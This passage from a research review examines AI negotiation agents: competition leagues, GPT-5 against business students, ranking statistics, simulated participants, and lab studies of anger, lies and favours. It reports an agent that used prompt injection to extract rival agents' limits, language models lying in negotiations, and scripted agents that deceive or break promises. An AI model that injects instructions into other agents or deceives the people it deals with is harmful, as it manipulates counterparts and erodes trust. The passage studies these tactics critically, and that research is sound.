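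The researchers had another language model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. Warm agents reached deals more often. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where trades between issues were possible, they also earned more points and created more value overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Dominance reduced the value the two sides created together.

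A warm agent can earn less per deal than a cold one but score higher overall because it reaches more deals. In an invented example, each agent gets 10 points if there is no deal. The warm agent reaches a deal 90 per cent of the time and earns 27 points from each, so it averages 25.3 points per negotiation. The cold agent earns 31 points per deal but reaches one only 70 per cent of the time, so it averages 24.7. A comparison of completed deals alone would favour the cold agent.

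The researchers also had the agents negotiate with people, some of them entrants and others recruited through LinkedIn and email. Anyone who completed at least five negotiations could win a prize based on their average result. The researchers report that, as of March 2024, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, or about six each. That date is probably a mistake for March 2025, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o-mini until July 2024.

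The researchers had 1,550 negotiations with people, far too few to rank the agents. They estimated that they would need at least 100 per agent. The design of the main competition implies about 200 agents, so they had roughly eight negotiations per agent and would need about 20,000 in total for a full ranking.

The evidence that the findings on warmth carry over to people is a correlation of 0.54 between people's and agents' ratings of how satisfying a negotiation had been. The researchers take this to suggest that their results generalise. One set of ratings accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in the other, so people and agents agree to some extent about what makes a negotiation satisfying. But the correlation doesn't show that warm agents reach more deals with people or that dominant ones get more out of them, and the paper reports no test of either.

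Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value in the agents' own contest, almost certainly wouldn't repeat that result against people. It used prompt injection to make other agents reveal what they were willing to accept, then answered any worse offer with a question popularised by the negotiation author Chris Voss, "how am I supposed to do that?" A person would read the injected command as an odd request and could ignore it. Even among agents, Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for its counterparts' satisfaction. The overall winner prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and hid its reasoning from the other side. It reached agreement 81 per cent of the time and ranked near the top for both value and satisfaction.

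### PieArena and the business students

*PieArena* provides the most direct comparison between a strong language model and people who know how to negotiate. Zhu and colleagues adapted its scenarios from MBA courses and recruited students who were finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. Each side had private values and a private BATNA, and the two sides could exchange free-text messages for up to six rounds.

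The researchers ranked 13 models against each other, but the students negotiated with only one, OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, in two forms. The basic form was the model with its instructions. The extended form added one component that tracked the negotiation and estimated the other side's preferences, and another that set goals and tactics for each round.

In the first exercise, held during the last lecture, students tried to sell a property to GPT-5, with price as the only issue. In the second, a final assignment done at home, they negotiated a job offer with several issues. Some students played the recruiter and others the candidate. Just before this assignment, they received extra teaching on how to find trades between issues. The researchers analysed a subset of each exercise in which half the students had moved first and, for the job offer, half had played each role.

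| Exercise | Students' role | Negotiations analysed | Students' share of surplus (%) | GPT-5's share of surplus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property price | Seller | 68 | 39.7 | 60.3 |
| Job offer | Recruiter or candidate | 40 | 53.8 | 46.2 |

GPT-5 claimed significantly more than the students on price. If a seller would accept as little as $100,000 and a buyer would pay up to $200,000, an equal split of the surplus would give a price of $150,000, while the average split in this exercise would give about $139,700. Both forms of the model beat the students, and the extra components didn't significantly raise its share. In the job negotiation the students did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

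About 92 per cent of the negotiations in each exercise ended in a deal, roughly twice the rate in the HAN pilot. The students had more reason to settle because they did not get a series of further attempts.

The exercises differed in too many other ways to show that people are weaker than language models at haggling but match them when there is something to trade. The students had extra teaching before the job negotiation, and they did it at home instead of in a lecture hall. In the property exercise the student was always the seller and GPT-5 always the buyer, so some of the model's lead could have come from being the buyer. Repeating the exercise with the roles reversed, or between two students, would show how much.

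The comparison of how well models and people create value is also indirect, because the models negotiated with their own copies and the students with each other. In a similar job negotiation, two copies of GPT-5 reached 96 per cent of the largest possible surplus, while pairs of students averaged 87 per cent. Other models did worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75 per cent. The extra components raised these two to about 90 and 86 per cent, and no model with them did significantly worse than the students. This is a better result for structured planning than Cosentino and colleagues got when they made models name something to give and something to ask for. But a model that cooperates well with its own copy may be worse at interpreting a person, who could hold different assumptions and explain themselves less clearly.

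GPT-5 may negotiate well partly because it is good at simple arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues found that its calculations were correct 99.6 per cent of the time in negotiations between models, compared with 5.4 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Some models also accepted deals worse than their BATNA. ERNIE-4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, did so in 5 per cent of cases.

Lying may also help explain the property result. Zhu and colleagues found that models lied more to each other when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23 per cent in the negotiations with several issues and 50 per cent in the price negotiation, while the rates for OpenAI's o4-mini-high were 6 and 47 per cent. They suggest that arguments about a price rest largely on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival quote or an urgent deadline. They did not test whether lying gave GPT-5 its lead over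 the students.

In the human leagues, agents that took more tended to be less popular, and the models' results show a similar pattern. A language model rated each negotiator's reputation, and models with better reputations than their opponents took smaller shares of the surplus, by about 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in reputation. That reduction is nearly as large as the gain associated with lying more. But the negotiators and the judge were all programs, and the students' shares against GPT-5 don't measure whether the students would have wanted to negotiate with it again.

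## What a league ranking can and cannot show

A league ranks agents by their average scores. If the organisers repeated it with other participants, some agents would change places by chance alone. How many would change places depends largely on how many people each agent negotiates with.

### How many people a ranking needs

The chance that a test detects a real difference is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. To calculate it, they express the difference between two agents in standard deviations, a measure of how widely single results scatter around an agent's average. If each agent meets n people, the difference between the two averages has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(2/n) standard deviations. An observed difference counts as significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80 per cent of the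 time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is therefore

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The early IAGO leagues had about 25 people per agent, so √(2/n) is 0.283 and d is about 0.8, which is a large gap. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen negotiation by the better agent would score higher than one by the worse agent 71 per cent of the time.

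The 2017 league had six agents, which make 15 pairs. With 15 tests, at least one is more likely to give a significant result by chance, so the organisers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. An observed difference then has to exceed 2.94 standard errors instead of 1.96, and d rises to (2.94 + 0.84) × 0.283, or 1.07.

| People per agent | One pair of agents | Six agents (15 pairs) | Eleven agents (55 pairs) |
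|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Mell and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of the 2017 scores, but it was probably no more than about 7 points, because otherwise Cena's lead of 6.86 points over Pinocchio would not have been so clearly significant. If the standard deviation was 7 points, LyingAgent's lead of 2.78 points over Cena was 0.4 standard deviations. If that was the true gap, LyingAgent would finish ahead of Cena in about 92 per cent of repeated leagues of the same size, but its lead would be significant in only 29 per cent. Giving LyingAgent first prize was reasonable, but the organisers would have needed about 100 people per agent to confirm that it was better than Cena.

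Small samples also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. With 25 people per agent and 15 pairs of agents to compare, an observed gap must be at least 0.83 standard deviations to be significant. If the true gap is 0.5, a significant result overstates it by at least two thirds. Equalist's 2018 win is more secure than most because its lead over the runner-up was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

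The organisers' further analyses are less reliable. In 2017 they tested whether each agent's score was related to the number of offers it made. LyingAgent (p = 0.003) and Elphaba (p = 0.043) scored higher when they made fewer offers, and Cena (p = 0.027) scored higher when it made more. Dividing the 5 per cent significance threshold among six tests lowers it to 0.008, and only LyingAgent's p-value is below that. LyingAgent's result comes from 21 negotiations instead of 25, probably because of crashes. If the software crashed more often in long or difficult sessions, the remaining sessions would make the agent look better than it was.

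The organisers of the MIT-led competition want each agent to have at least 100 negotiations with people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes how they chose the number for the contest between agents. They took 200 results for each agent from a preliminary round, drew from these at random to simulate 1,000 competitions of a given size, and looked for the size at which the same agent won at least 95 per cent of the time. Between 100 and 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough. This method treats the gaps in the preliminary results as the true gaps, although luck may have widened the winner's lead. It also tests only whether first place is stable. Agents in the middle of a ranking are usually closer together, so it may take more negotiations to order them reliably.

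### Whole agents and their parts

If the organisers assign people to agents at random, a league is a sound experiment for comparing whole agents. It can show that meeting LyingAgent instead of Pinocchio reduced the points people earned, but not which part of LyingAgent's behaviour caused the reduction, because the two agents differed in friendliness, how they used what people told them and whether they lied.

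Mell and colleagues write that Cena relied on tactics such as expressing anger to claim value. But Cena's high opening demand and slow concessions might have earned as much without the anger. Comparing Cena with the milder Wotan doesn't isolate the effect of anger, because Wotan also conceded faster and made only complete offers.

An experimenter could find the effect of each of an agent's features by testing every combination of them. An agent with five features that can each be on or off has 2⁵ = 32 versions, and testing each on 25 people would take 800 participants. Chawla and Lucas built Pilot from separate policies for its behaviour, messages and expressions, each containing several tactics, so a full test of Pilot would need far more. Removing one feature from a winning agent and testing both versions needs fewer participants. Aydoğan and colleagues note that ANAC publishes the code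 of its agents, so other researchers can do this.

Language models make it easier to build such versions. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose giving agents target levels of warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 for each, and changing one while holding the other fixed. In the MIT-led competition, which Vaccaro and Curhan helped run, entrants chose how warm to make their agents. People who wrote warm prompts may also have prepared their agents better, and the main statistical model didn't adjust for this because it included only warmth and dominance. Assigning the levels would remove this problem. It wouldn't guarantee that only the agent's manner changed, because a model told to be warmer may also make more generous offers. Vaccaro and Curhan add that a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80.

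### Liking an agent after the deal

In the IAGO leagues, participants rated an agent after they knew what deal they had got. One of the three likeability questions asked how satisfied they were with the agreement, so a bad deal could lower the rating even if the participant had no complaint about the agent's manner. The organisers take the close correlation between answers to the three questions in 2017 (Cronbach's alpha of 0.88) as a sign of a reliable scale, but the answers would also correlate if the deal influenced all three.

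Several explanations fit the finding that people liked agents less when the agents won by more. Losing may have annoyed them. Hostile agents may have won more concessions and been disliked for their hostility, in which case the score itself did not cause the dislike. Participants' personalities could also matter, since someone who hates haggling may give in early and dislike any opponent. Mell and colleagues say their results do not settle the causal question, which they call a drawback of studying competition entries whose exact strategies remain partly a "black box".

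The 2018 league collected data for a somewhat better test of whether being liked helps an agent. Participants rated the agent after each of the three negotiations, so their first rating came before the second deal. If being liked helps, those who liked the agent more after the first negotiation should have given it more in the second. The organisers instead added the three ratings together, which lost their order. Even the better test would have had a weakness, because people who enjoyed the first negotiation may simply have been more generous.

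The 2018 analysis covered 240 people, but they negotiated with only 11 agents, and people who faced the same agent had a similar experience. For a question about what kind of agent people like, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 11 than to 240.

### Whose behaviour a league measures

Mell and colleagues used only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to reduce cultural variation. This makes it easier to tell agents apart but gives no evidence about how the same agents would do with people in other countries.

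The stakes were low. If the lottery had five $10 prizes for 150 people, the average stake was 33 cents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) paid participants their gains from one of two trading games. They took home $12.24 on average, of which $4 was guaranteed. Low stakes could distort a league in either direction. Someone with 33 cents at risk may not bother to check whether a deal is fair, but also loses little by walking out on a rude agent.

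The organisers also assigned participants their preferences. This makes it possible to score every deal exactly, but it excludes a large part of ordinary bargaining. No agent in the leagues could change what an item was worth to a person, as a car dealer might by persuading a buyer that a long warranty is worth having. People may also reveal priorities they read off a table more freely than they would reveal how badly they need a job.

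Sessions of seven or ten minutes favour agents that save time by making only complete offers, as Wotan and Pilot did. With a week to negotiate, an agent would lose little by building up a deal piece by piece, and a person could think an offer over or ask a friend about it. An agent's rank in short sessions is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a slow negotiation.

### The best of many attempts

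The 2025 pilot ranked people, and its scoring rule added another kind of luck. According to ANAC, the organisers dropped each person's lowest score in each scenario. If someone had more than four negotiations in a scenario, only the best three counted. With three scenarios, at most nine results could count, so at least 168 of one winner's 177 results and 194 of the other's 203 had no direct effect on their scores.

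Suppose a player never improves and is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 100 on each attempt. On average, n such scores divide the range into n + 1 equal parts. With five attempts, the best score averages about 83, the second 67 and the third 50, so the best three average about 67. In general, the best three of n attempts average 100 × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

The table also includes a player who more closely resembles the pilot's participants. This player reaches a deal 45 per cent of the time, scoring between 50 and 100, and otherwise scores nothing. The player's average over all attempts is 34, close to the pilot's average of 32.

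| Attempts per scenario | Best three, any score from 0 to 100 | Best three, with 45% deals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 53 |
| 20 | 90 | 89 |
| 60 | 97 | 96 |
| Average of all attempts | 50 | 34 |

The winners averaged roughly 60 attempts per scenario and scored 95.6 and 95.4, about what the invented second player would score with no gain in skill. This doesn't prove that the winners were merely lucky, because the invented player finds deals worth nearly 100 by chance, whereas a real agent may grant them only to someone who has learned how to get them. One participant who negotiated only 22 times scored 74.4, ahead of another who negotiated 73 times, so skill or luck also mattered. But across all 27 participants, the rank correlation between final score and number of negotiations is 0.95, so ranking them by number of attempts would have given much the same order.

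In one version of its 2026 call for submissions, ANAC says that a "best sessions" rule lets people practise and improve without being penalised for low early scores. That is a sensible aim, since someone new to the interface may waste the first few negotiations. The organisers could achieve it without rewarding people for making more attempts by treating a fixed number of early sessions as practice and averaging a fixed number of later ones. The other version of the call doesn't mention the rule.

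The rule also affects how agents rank in a league, because it encourages people to hold out for excellent deals. An agent that offers fair but unremarkable deals would then often end up with no agreement, even though people with only one chance might gladly have accepted them.

### Simulated people as a filter

A simulated qualifying round, like the one planned for HAN 2026, is attractive because simulated participants cost much less than real ones. ANAC describes the simulated negotiators as "verified" but doesn't explain in its call for submissions how the organisers verified them.

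If the simulation is a poor guide, the simulated round can eliminate an agent that people would have responded to well, and no later result would reveal the mistake. Suppose scores against simulated and real people have a correlation of 0.5. An agent two standard deviations better than average with real people would then have about a 12 per cent chance of falling in the bottom half of the simulated round, and about a 35 per cent chance of being eliminated if only the top quarter went through.

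*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people negotiate the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, but the buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. The data on people came from an earlier study. For each of four small OpenAI models, two copies negotiated with each other 100 times.

People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint of the range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. The other two models settled at $226,300 and $228,500. As sellers, three of the four models often disclosed their lowest acceptable price, against their instructions.

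To compare how the two sides conceded, the researchers fitted a curve to each negotiator's offers:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The anchor d is the price at the curve's centre, b is half the total concession, a is the speed of the change, and c shifts the change earlier or later. Human buyers and sellers had anchors within about $500 of the midpoint, while every model's buyer had an anchor of $225,000. The paper also calls the anchor an opening offer, but that can't be right for the human players, because the buyers' typical anchor was higher than the sellers'.

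The concession-rigidity index is the share of the negotiation outside the steep part of the curve, which lasts 1.32/|a| turns. Human buyers scored 0.64 in negotiations of between five and six turns, so they made most of their concessions within about two turns. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer scored 0.008, so it conceded steadily almost throughout. The sellers' scores differed less, at 0.72 for people and 0.56 to 0.74 for the models. These measures are rough because fitting the curve meant estimating four numbers from a handful of offers, but the final prices don't depend on the curve.

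The models' behaviour also changed with details that should have mattered less than bargaining power. The researchers created six situations in which one or both sides had a strong or weak alternative and more or less time. Without a description of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six. With it, the typical price ranged from $230,000 to $233,800. An organiser who simulates people with such a model could therefore change the league's results by adding a description of this kind.

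Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they can't establish this from four small models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 did much better in *PieArena*. Still, a stronger negotiator isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a person, because a simulated participant should make the mistakes that people make.

Qian and colleagues show that negotiators can get similar results while behaving differently. They recruited 216 people in the United States to play a trading game in groups of three. Each player had ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, from 10 cents to $1. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another valued it at 90, moving it from the first to the second created 70 cents of value, which the two could share if the second paid for it in green chips. Players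 took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals per game and no conversation.

The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, which were programs written for this game. Each Bayesian agent kept a probability for every set of values the other players might have. It ruled out values that didn't fit the trades the others accepted or refused, and proposed the trade it expected to gain the most from.

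In the three-colour version, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible total gain and the best language-model groups achieved 62 per cent. The Bayesian agents achieved between 74 and 80 per cent across the three versions. A ranking by total gain would put people and GPT-4o next to each other, but they traded differently. People usually proposed to swap similar numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other language models usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused.

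The study never mixed the groups, so it can't show what happens when a person plays against one of these programs. But it suggests how a simulated round could mislead. If the simulated people are as generous as the models in this game, an agent that waits for good offers will do well, but real people who expect an even exchange may never make those offers. The study used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and newer models may concede less.

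### Correcting a simulation with real people

Researchers who favour simulations can reply that simulated people don't need to be realistic if researchers can measure and correct the error. Vaccaro and Curhan propose running large experiments between AI agents and using smaller samples of people to find where the results differ. They regard the simulated results as informative about people, but not interchangeable with human results.

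In the simplest version of the method, researchers have an agent negotiate with real people and with a simulation of each of them, perhaps based on a questionnaire. Suppose the agent averages 31 points against the simulated participants and 26 against the real ones. The simulation then overstates the agent's score by 5 points. If the agent averages 30 points against 1,000 more simulated people, subtracting 5 gives a corrected estimate of 25. The method requires the real participants to be representative of the people the researchers want to study.

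How much this helps depends on how well the simulation predicts which people will give the agent more points. If real and simulated results have a correlation of r, and the simulated results are plentiful and weighted as well as possible, the random variance falls to 1 − r² of what it would be with the real people alone. With r = 0.5, 25 participants give only as much precision as about 33 would without the simulation. With r = 0.9, they give as much as about 132, more than the 100 that the MIT-led organisers want, so an accurate simulation could solve the leagues' sample-size problem.

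*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulation's success in earlier studies can't rule out a systematic error in the next one, whereas calibration can if its assumptions hold. The paper cites a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A league that relied on simulated participants might therefore show many differences between agents that would not appear with real people.

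Other work also keeps people in the process. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on their use in economics, concludes that simulated participants can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out tests that a simulation must pass before researchers use its estimates. Its method covers averages and does not validate the simulated behaviour of individuals.

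The evidence closest to a league comes from groups that discussed foreign policy. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an earlier experiment in which people decided together or advised a leader. In five of six comparisons, a change in the scenario moved the simulated groups in the same direction as the human ones. Adding the simulated responses to a small, unrepresentative human sample sometimes improved the estimate. The researchers recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. But predicting the direction of an effect is easier than ranking 20 agents, and the participants weren't bargaining for points.

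Calibration is least reliable when an agent does something new. A correction measured with agents that concede slowly may be wrong for the first agent that offers to exchange favours. The organisers would have to test that agent with people to find out, so they can't safely use last year's correction to choose which of this year's agents to test with people.

### Strategies nobody planned to test

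In a league, the organisers only set the rules, and dozens of entrants competing for a prize look for whatever works, whereas an experimenter has to decide in advance what to vary. *Advancing AI Negotiations* cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod as its model. In the 1980s, he invited experts to submit strategies for a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal.

The clearest examples are tactics that the organisers had not meant to allow. In the 2019 league, Draft and Dona dictated how people stated their preferences and took the first two places, though the league was not designed to test whether people would accept this. In the MIT-led competition, an entrant used prompt injection to extract other agents' limits, a tactic with no counterpart in older negotiation theory. Equalist's success was less surprising because researchers had already studied favours between negotiators, though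 its particular plan came from a team of entrants.

A league also tests several versions of the same idea. If the only friendly agent in an experiment earns less, the cause may be something else about that agent. That explanation is less likely when several teams build friendly agents independently and all the agents earn less.

These advantages depend on letting unusual agents negotiate with people. Draft won because people followed its instructions. A qualifying round against simulated people who ignored those instructions might have eliminated it, and the organisers would then not have learned that real people comply.

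## Laboratory experiments on anger, lies and favours

The 2017 league could not show whether Cena won points through its extreme demands or its hostile messages. Laboratory experiments can test such tactics separately, and researchers at the University of Southern California have run many with scripted agents.

### Anger, with the offers held fixed

Psychologists had already found that anger can win concessions between people. In experiments by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues, participants believed they were bargaining with another person, but a program was sending scripted offers. They conceded most to an angry opponent, less to one that showed no emotion, and least to a happy one. The researchers argue that people treat emotion as a clue to the other side's limits. An angry opponent seems to need a better deal and might walk away, while a happy one would probably settle for less.

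*The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) tested whether this also happens when people are told they face a computer. In the experiment, 150 students each played the seller of a consignment of mobile phones and negotiated the price, warranty and length of the service contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points, and a higher score gave a better chance of winning $100. The agent made everyone the same six offers, which rose in value to the seller from 110 to 285 points. After the participant's first, third and fifth offers, the agent showed anger, happiness or no emotion. Some participants saw this as typed text, such as "I am starting to get really angry", and others saw an animated face.

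The researchers measured how far each person lowered their own demand between their first offer and their sixth.

| Agent's expression | People analysed | Average drop in demand (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 41 | 150.6 |
| Neutral | 45 | 99.7 |
| Happy | 40 | 48.3 |

People conceded about three times as much to the angry agent as to the happy one (p < 0.01), and showing the emotion as text or as a face made no significant difference. They also conceded more to the angry agent than to the neutral one, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.159), so the experiment does not show that anger works better than showing no emotion. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which takes about 100 people per group to detect reliably.

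The table leaves out 24 people who reached a deal before the sixth round. Following van Kleef's team, the researchers excluded them because they thought these people were probably not taking the task seriously. This could distort the result, because someone who gives in to an angry agent in the fourth round has made a large concession that the table doesn't count. The agent also expressed anger regardless of what people did, so it complained about generous offers as well as mean ones.

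Two years later, de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, repeated the task with angry and neutral faces. They told some participants that a computer program controlled the face and others that another participant did. In fact, everyone negotiated with the same program, which made the same six offers as in 2011. The averages below are for the 72 people analysed.

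| Participants believed they faced | Drop in demand, neutral face | Drop in demand, angry face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer program | 157.3 | 166.8 | 9.5 |
| Another participant | 101.5 | 286.7 | 185.2 |

Anger had a large effect on people who thought it came from a person (p = 0.003) and almost none on those who thought it came from a program (p = 0.84). The paper does not test whether these two effects differ, but a calculation from its published averages and standard deviations indicates that they do (p of about 0.02). The groups were small, and the figures imply that only 12 people saw an angry face and believed that a person controlled it.

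The average of the two experiments' estimates for a declared computer, weighted towards the more precise one, is a gain of about 40 points out of 760 from acting angry. The 95 per cent range runs from a loss of 8 to a gain of 87. Even this may overstate the benefit. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that giving their earlier agents names such as Ethan may have left some participants unsure what they were dealing with. An openly artificial agent may therefore gain little or nothing by acting angry.

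Displays of emotions other than anger may work better. *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, describes a study led by Gratch in which people accepted worse deals when a computer opponent expressed disappointment.

People may also be less likely to choose an agent as a partner later if it fakes emotion. In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, de Melo and colleagues, 2011), people negotiated with several agents and then chose one for a game in which they entrusted it with some of their resources. Among the agents that displayed emotion, people generally preferred those whose expressions matched their actions.

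Most of the research on anger also involves issues that, as *Interpersonal Effects of Emotions in Morally charged Negotiations* notes, have no moral or sentimental significance for the participants. Two relatives dividing a dead parent's belongings might respond to anger differently from a student selling imaginary phones.

### Rude words and tough offers

Mell and Gratch tested tone and openness together in their 2017 experiment with Pinocchio and three other agents. They recruited 196 people through Mechanical Turk. Two agents were nice and two were nasty. When turning down an offer, a nice agent apologised and explained that it didn't seem fair, while a nasty one just said "That's not fair." Nice agents looked sad at bad offers, and nasty agents looked angry. One agent of each kind answered questions about its preferences freely, while the other revealed a preference only after the person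 had revealed one. All four used the same rules for making and accepting offers, and none of them lied.

The person and the agent divided 20 items, five of each of four kinds. The kinds were worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points per item to the person and 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the agent. A perfect trade gave each side 35 points, and each got 4 if they failed to agree.

Negotiations with agents that held back their preferences ended with fewer joint points (p = 0.016), and both sides did worse. More of these negotiations ran out of time, and each one that did yielded a total of 8 points instead of a possible 70. Participants sent the reserved agents more messages and told them more about their own preferences, but this did not make up for the failed deals.

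Nasty agents finished further ahead of their opponents than nice ones did (p = 0.017), which seems to support rudeness as a tactic, but the finding that they win more often comes from only 56 negotiations. The four agents together won 30 of these and lost 26. The other 140 negotiations ended level, apparently including those in which both sides got 4 points for failing to agree.

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) did not reproduce this result in a later experiment with almost as many people, reported in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. They kept the nice and nasty tones but varied the toughness of the offers instead of openness about preferences. Fair agents built up a balanced deal piece by piece. Tough agents began by demanding nearly everything, made one moderate concession when the person objected, and then conceded in much smaller steps. The nasty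 version of the fair agent replied "Well, so does your face!" if a participant told it that its offer sucked.

| Agent's offers | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 32.0 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| Tough | 36.6 | 24.7 | 61.3 |

Tough offers increased the agent's average lead from 2 points to nearly 12 while barely changing the combined total. Tone had no detectable effect on either side's points. This suggests that Cena succeeded in the league mainly because of its demands, and that it could have been polite without losing much.

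The experiment probably understates the risks of being tough. All four agents were programmed to make a last offer slightly in the person's favour if time was running out, so even the tough agents softened near the deadline. The researchers also left out people whose negotiation timed out, although failing to reach a deal is the usual risk of being stubborn. In this experiment, though, the fair agents may have failed more often. Participants were assigned evenly at random, but 110 people who met a tough agent remained in the analysis and only 80 who met a fair one. Building a deal one item at a time may have taken too long.

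### The fixed-pie lie on its own

*Fixed-pie Lie in Action* describes two experiments on IAGO. In the first, the lying agent won more points and still seemed fair.

In the second study, Nazari, Lucas and Gratch looked at how far such agents could push for more. The agents again gained many points but left people dissatisfied. This fits the two-to-one limit described earlier, beyond which a deal looks unfair even to someone who believes the lie.

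Nazari, Lucas and Gratch doubt that exploitative agents would succeed in the long term. Testing this would require people to negotiate with the lying agent again, preferably after some of them had learned that it had lied.

### Asking for a favour and returning it

Negotiation teachers recommend keeping an informal ledger of who owes whom a favour. In *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations* (2015), Mell, Lucas and Gratch tested whether an agent could use this idea to create value. Participants spent coloured chips to move around a board and negotiated with the agent five times. In each of the first four negotiations, the agent made one offer, which the person could accept or refuse. The offers came in pairs, in which the agent stood to gain from the first and the person might gain from the second.

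| Rounds | Agent's offer (person / agent) | If the person refuses (person / agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, all agents | 1 / 32 | 2 / 8 |
| 2 and 4, agents that gave something back | 32 / 1 | 8 / 2 |
| 2 and 4, agents that did not | 4 / 8 | 8 / 2 |

If the person refused both offers in a pair, the person and the agent each finished with 10 points. If the person accepted a bad deal in the first round and the agent made up for it in the second, as promised, each finished with 33. If the agent instead gave nothing back and the person refused its second offer, the person finished with 9 points and the agent with 34. Breaking the promise gained the agent only 1 point and left the person with 24 fewer.

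The researchers varied what the agents said and what they did separately. Half of the agents asked for the first deal as a favour, adding "I'll really owe you one", while the others called the deal acceptable. Within each group, half gave something back and half did not. An agent could keep a promise, break one, be generous without having promised anything, or be selfish without having promised anything.

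Only 73 of the 167 people analysed accepted the first offer, although accepting left them 1 point worse off than refusing. Those who accepted after the agent asked for a favour and then got nothing back were much less likely to accept the next lopsided offer (p < 0.001). The poor second offer alone does not explain this, because people reacted less strongly when the agent had not promised anything.

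In the fifth negotiation, the person made the offer and the agent accepted any offer. People who had heard the favour language found deals worth an average of 25.0 joint points out of a possible 32, compared with 22.2 for the others (p = 0.025). Their joint scores were higher even if the agent had broken its promises. Mell and colleagues think that talk of favours draws people's attention to possible trades. The person kept about 1.8 of the extra 2.8 points. People gave the agent more if it had made generous offers earlier (p = 0.022), whether or not it had called them favours.

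The comparison between kept and broken promises is fairly convincing, because the two agents behaved identically in the first round. Some of the other comparisons are weaker. Among people who accepted the first offer, those who had heard the favour language were more likely to complete the second exchange as well, but the language may have changed what sort of person accepted that offer. The researchers also excluded 102 of their 269 recruits for failing checks after the game, by which time the agent's behaviour could have affected how closely they paid attention.

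The study can't show whether people overpay for favours, as they apparently did with Equalist in 2018, because here the agent did the repaying.

The effect of asking someone for a favour may depend on their personality. In *Towards a Repeated Negotiating Agent that Treats People Individually* (2018), Mell, Lucas and colleagues again had people play repeated take-it-or-leave-it games with agents and compared the results with personality measures. Asking for favours worked with cooperative people but backfired with selfish ones. Machiavellian people, who are comfortable manipulating others, punished poor offers. The researchers suggest that an agent could learn a person's type once and use it in later negotiations. Experimenters can't assign personality, however, so another trait that tends to go with selfishness could explain the difference.

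### What people ask their own agents to do

So far the designer has chosen the agent's tactics. When an agent represents a user, the user may choose them, and might authorise tactics they would not use in person. A 2020 paper by Mell and colleagues introduced the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory, a questionnaire that measures which tactics people would authorise. People rate each of 17 tactics from 1 (would never authorise it) to 7 (certainly would). The first of the paper's three studies, with 741 people, produced these averages.

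| Type of tactic | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Opening with a demand far above what one hopes to get | 5.18 |
| Withholding information | Hiding one's real bottom line | 5.09 |
| Positive emotion | Expressing sympathy with the opponent | 4.87 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerating one's alternatives to a deal | 3.69 |
| Negative emotion | Showing anger to win concessions | 3.40 |

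People were much more willing to hide the truth than to contradict it, which fits the 2017 league, where they rarely made false statements. They were also happy to authorise tough bargaining, the tactic that had the largest effect on points in the paper's third study.

Half the participants imagined negotiating over something important, such as a car or a house, themselves, and half imagined programming an agent to do it for them. The researchers combined withholding, misrepresentation and negative emotion into one deception score. It averaged 4.17 for those with an agent and 3.86 for those without (p = 0.001), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

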